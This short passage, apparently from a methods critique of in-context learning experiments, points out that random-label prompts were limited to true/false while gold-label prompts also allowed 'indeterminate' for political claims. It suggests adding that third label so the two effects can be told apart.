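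Random-label prompts have an extra disadvantage on this test because their labels are only true or false. The gold-label prompts included a third label, "indeterminate", for the political claims. The difference in results between the two kinds of prompt therefore reflects which answers the demonstrations showed as possible, as well as whether the labels were correct. Adding "indeterminate" to the random labels would separate these effects and would still require no knowledge of the right answers.
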